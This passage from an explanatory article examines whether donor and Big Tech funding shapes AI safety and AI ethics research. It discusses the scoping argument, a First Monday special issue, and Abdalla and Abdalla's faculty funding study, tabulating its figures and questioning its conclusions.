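Researchers may also have preferred safety for reasons unrelated to donors. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument", which holds that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into specific changes in how engineers build and train a model. A computer science student can start work on a robot that avoids dangerous mistakes without settling what a just society would look like. But ethics researchers have also produced plenty of technical work, such as methods for measuring bias, so the scoping argument can explain only part of the difference.

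Some of Gebru's allies think that the discipline itself discourages certain questions. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, which Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited for papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found many of the papers too negative about the research community. The editors blame this partly on the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists. Rejected writers often think their reviewers were biased, but if Burrell and Metcalf are right, AI research would avoid some questions even if effective altruists had never funded it.

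### Money from technology companies

AI ethics is not free of interested donors either. Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, using personal websites and CVs to find out who had received money from 14 large technology companies. They left out everyone for whom they couldn't find enough information:

| Computer science faculty | Had received grants or awards from the companies | Had received these, funding as a student, or employment |
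|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Abdalla and Abdalla found that 58% of AI ethics faculty with known funding had received a grant or award from Big Tech at some point in their careers, perhaps for work unrelated to ethics. This doesn't show that 58% "are looking to Big Tech for money", as they conclude. They had funding information for only 33 of the 49 ethics researchers, so the share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The 58% figure was the same for AI faculty in general, which gives no sign that companies were seeking out ethicists in particular.

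The companies' financial ties were widespread, though. Large technology companies were among the sponsors of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in each of its first three years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from this conference and one other. In the journals Nature and Science, 10 of 17 opinion articles on AI's effects on society had at least one author with past or present financial ties to the companies.

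Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need grants will tend to adjust their questions to suit their funders, even if nobody intends this. They do not claim that companies set out to manipulate academics. They also mention leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those instructions did not apply to professors with grants. Like the critics of effective altruist donors, Abdalla and Abdalla show that researchers depend on the money but not that they changed their topics to get it.

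"The Elephant in the Room" (2023), by Mohamed Abdalla and six others, reported that industry presence among authors in natural language processing research rose by 180% between 2017 and 2022. This again measures companies' involvement in research rather than their influence on it.

Company money and effective altruist money put different pressures on researchers. A company may sell the product that a researcher criticises, which gives it a more direct interest in the result than most alignment donors have. But a professor whom one company turns down can apply to another, whereas alignment researchers rejected by Coefficient Giving have far fewer other funders to apply to. Rival companies may still share an interest, such as avoiding strict regulation.

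Companies also influence research through access to their systems. According to Transformer, less than a decade ago a university laboratory could train a language model with a handful of specialised chips. The most capable models now belong to companies, and academics who want to study them in detail often need the developer's permission. Abdalla and Abdalla thought this made critical research almost impossible without a conflict of interest, and proposed laws requiring companies to open their systems to independent academics.
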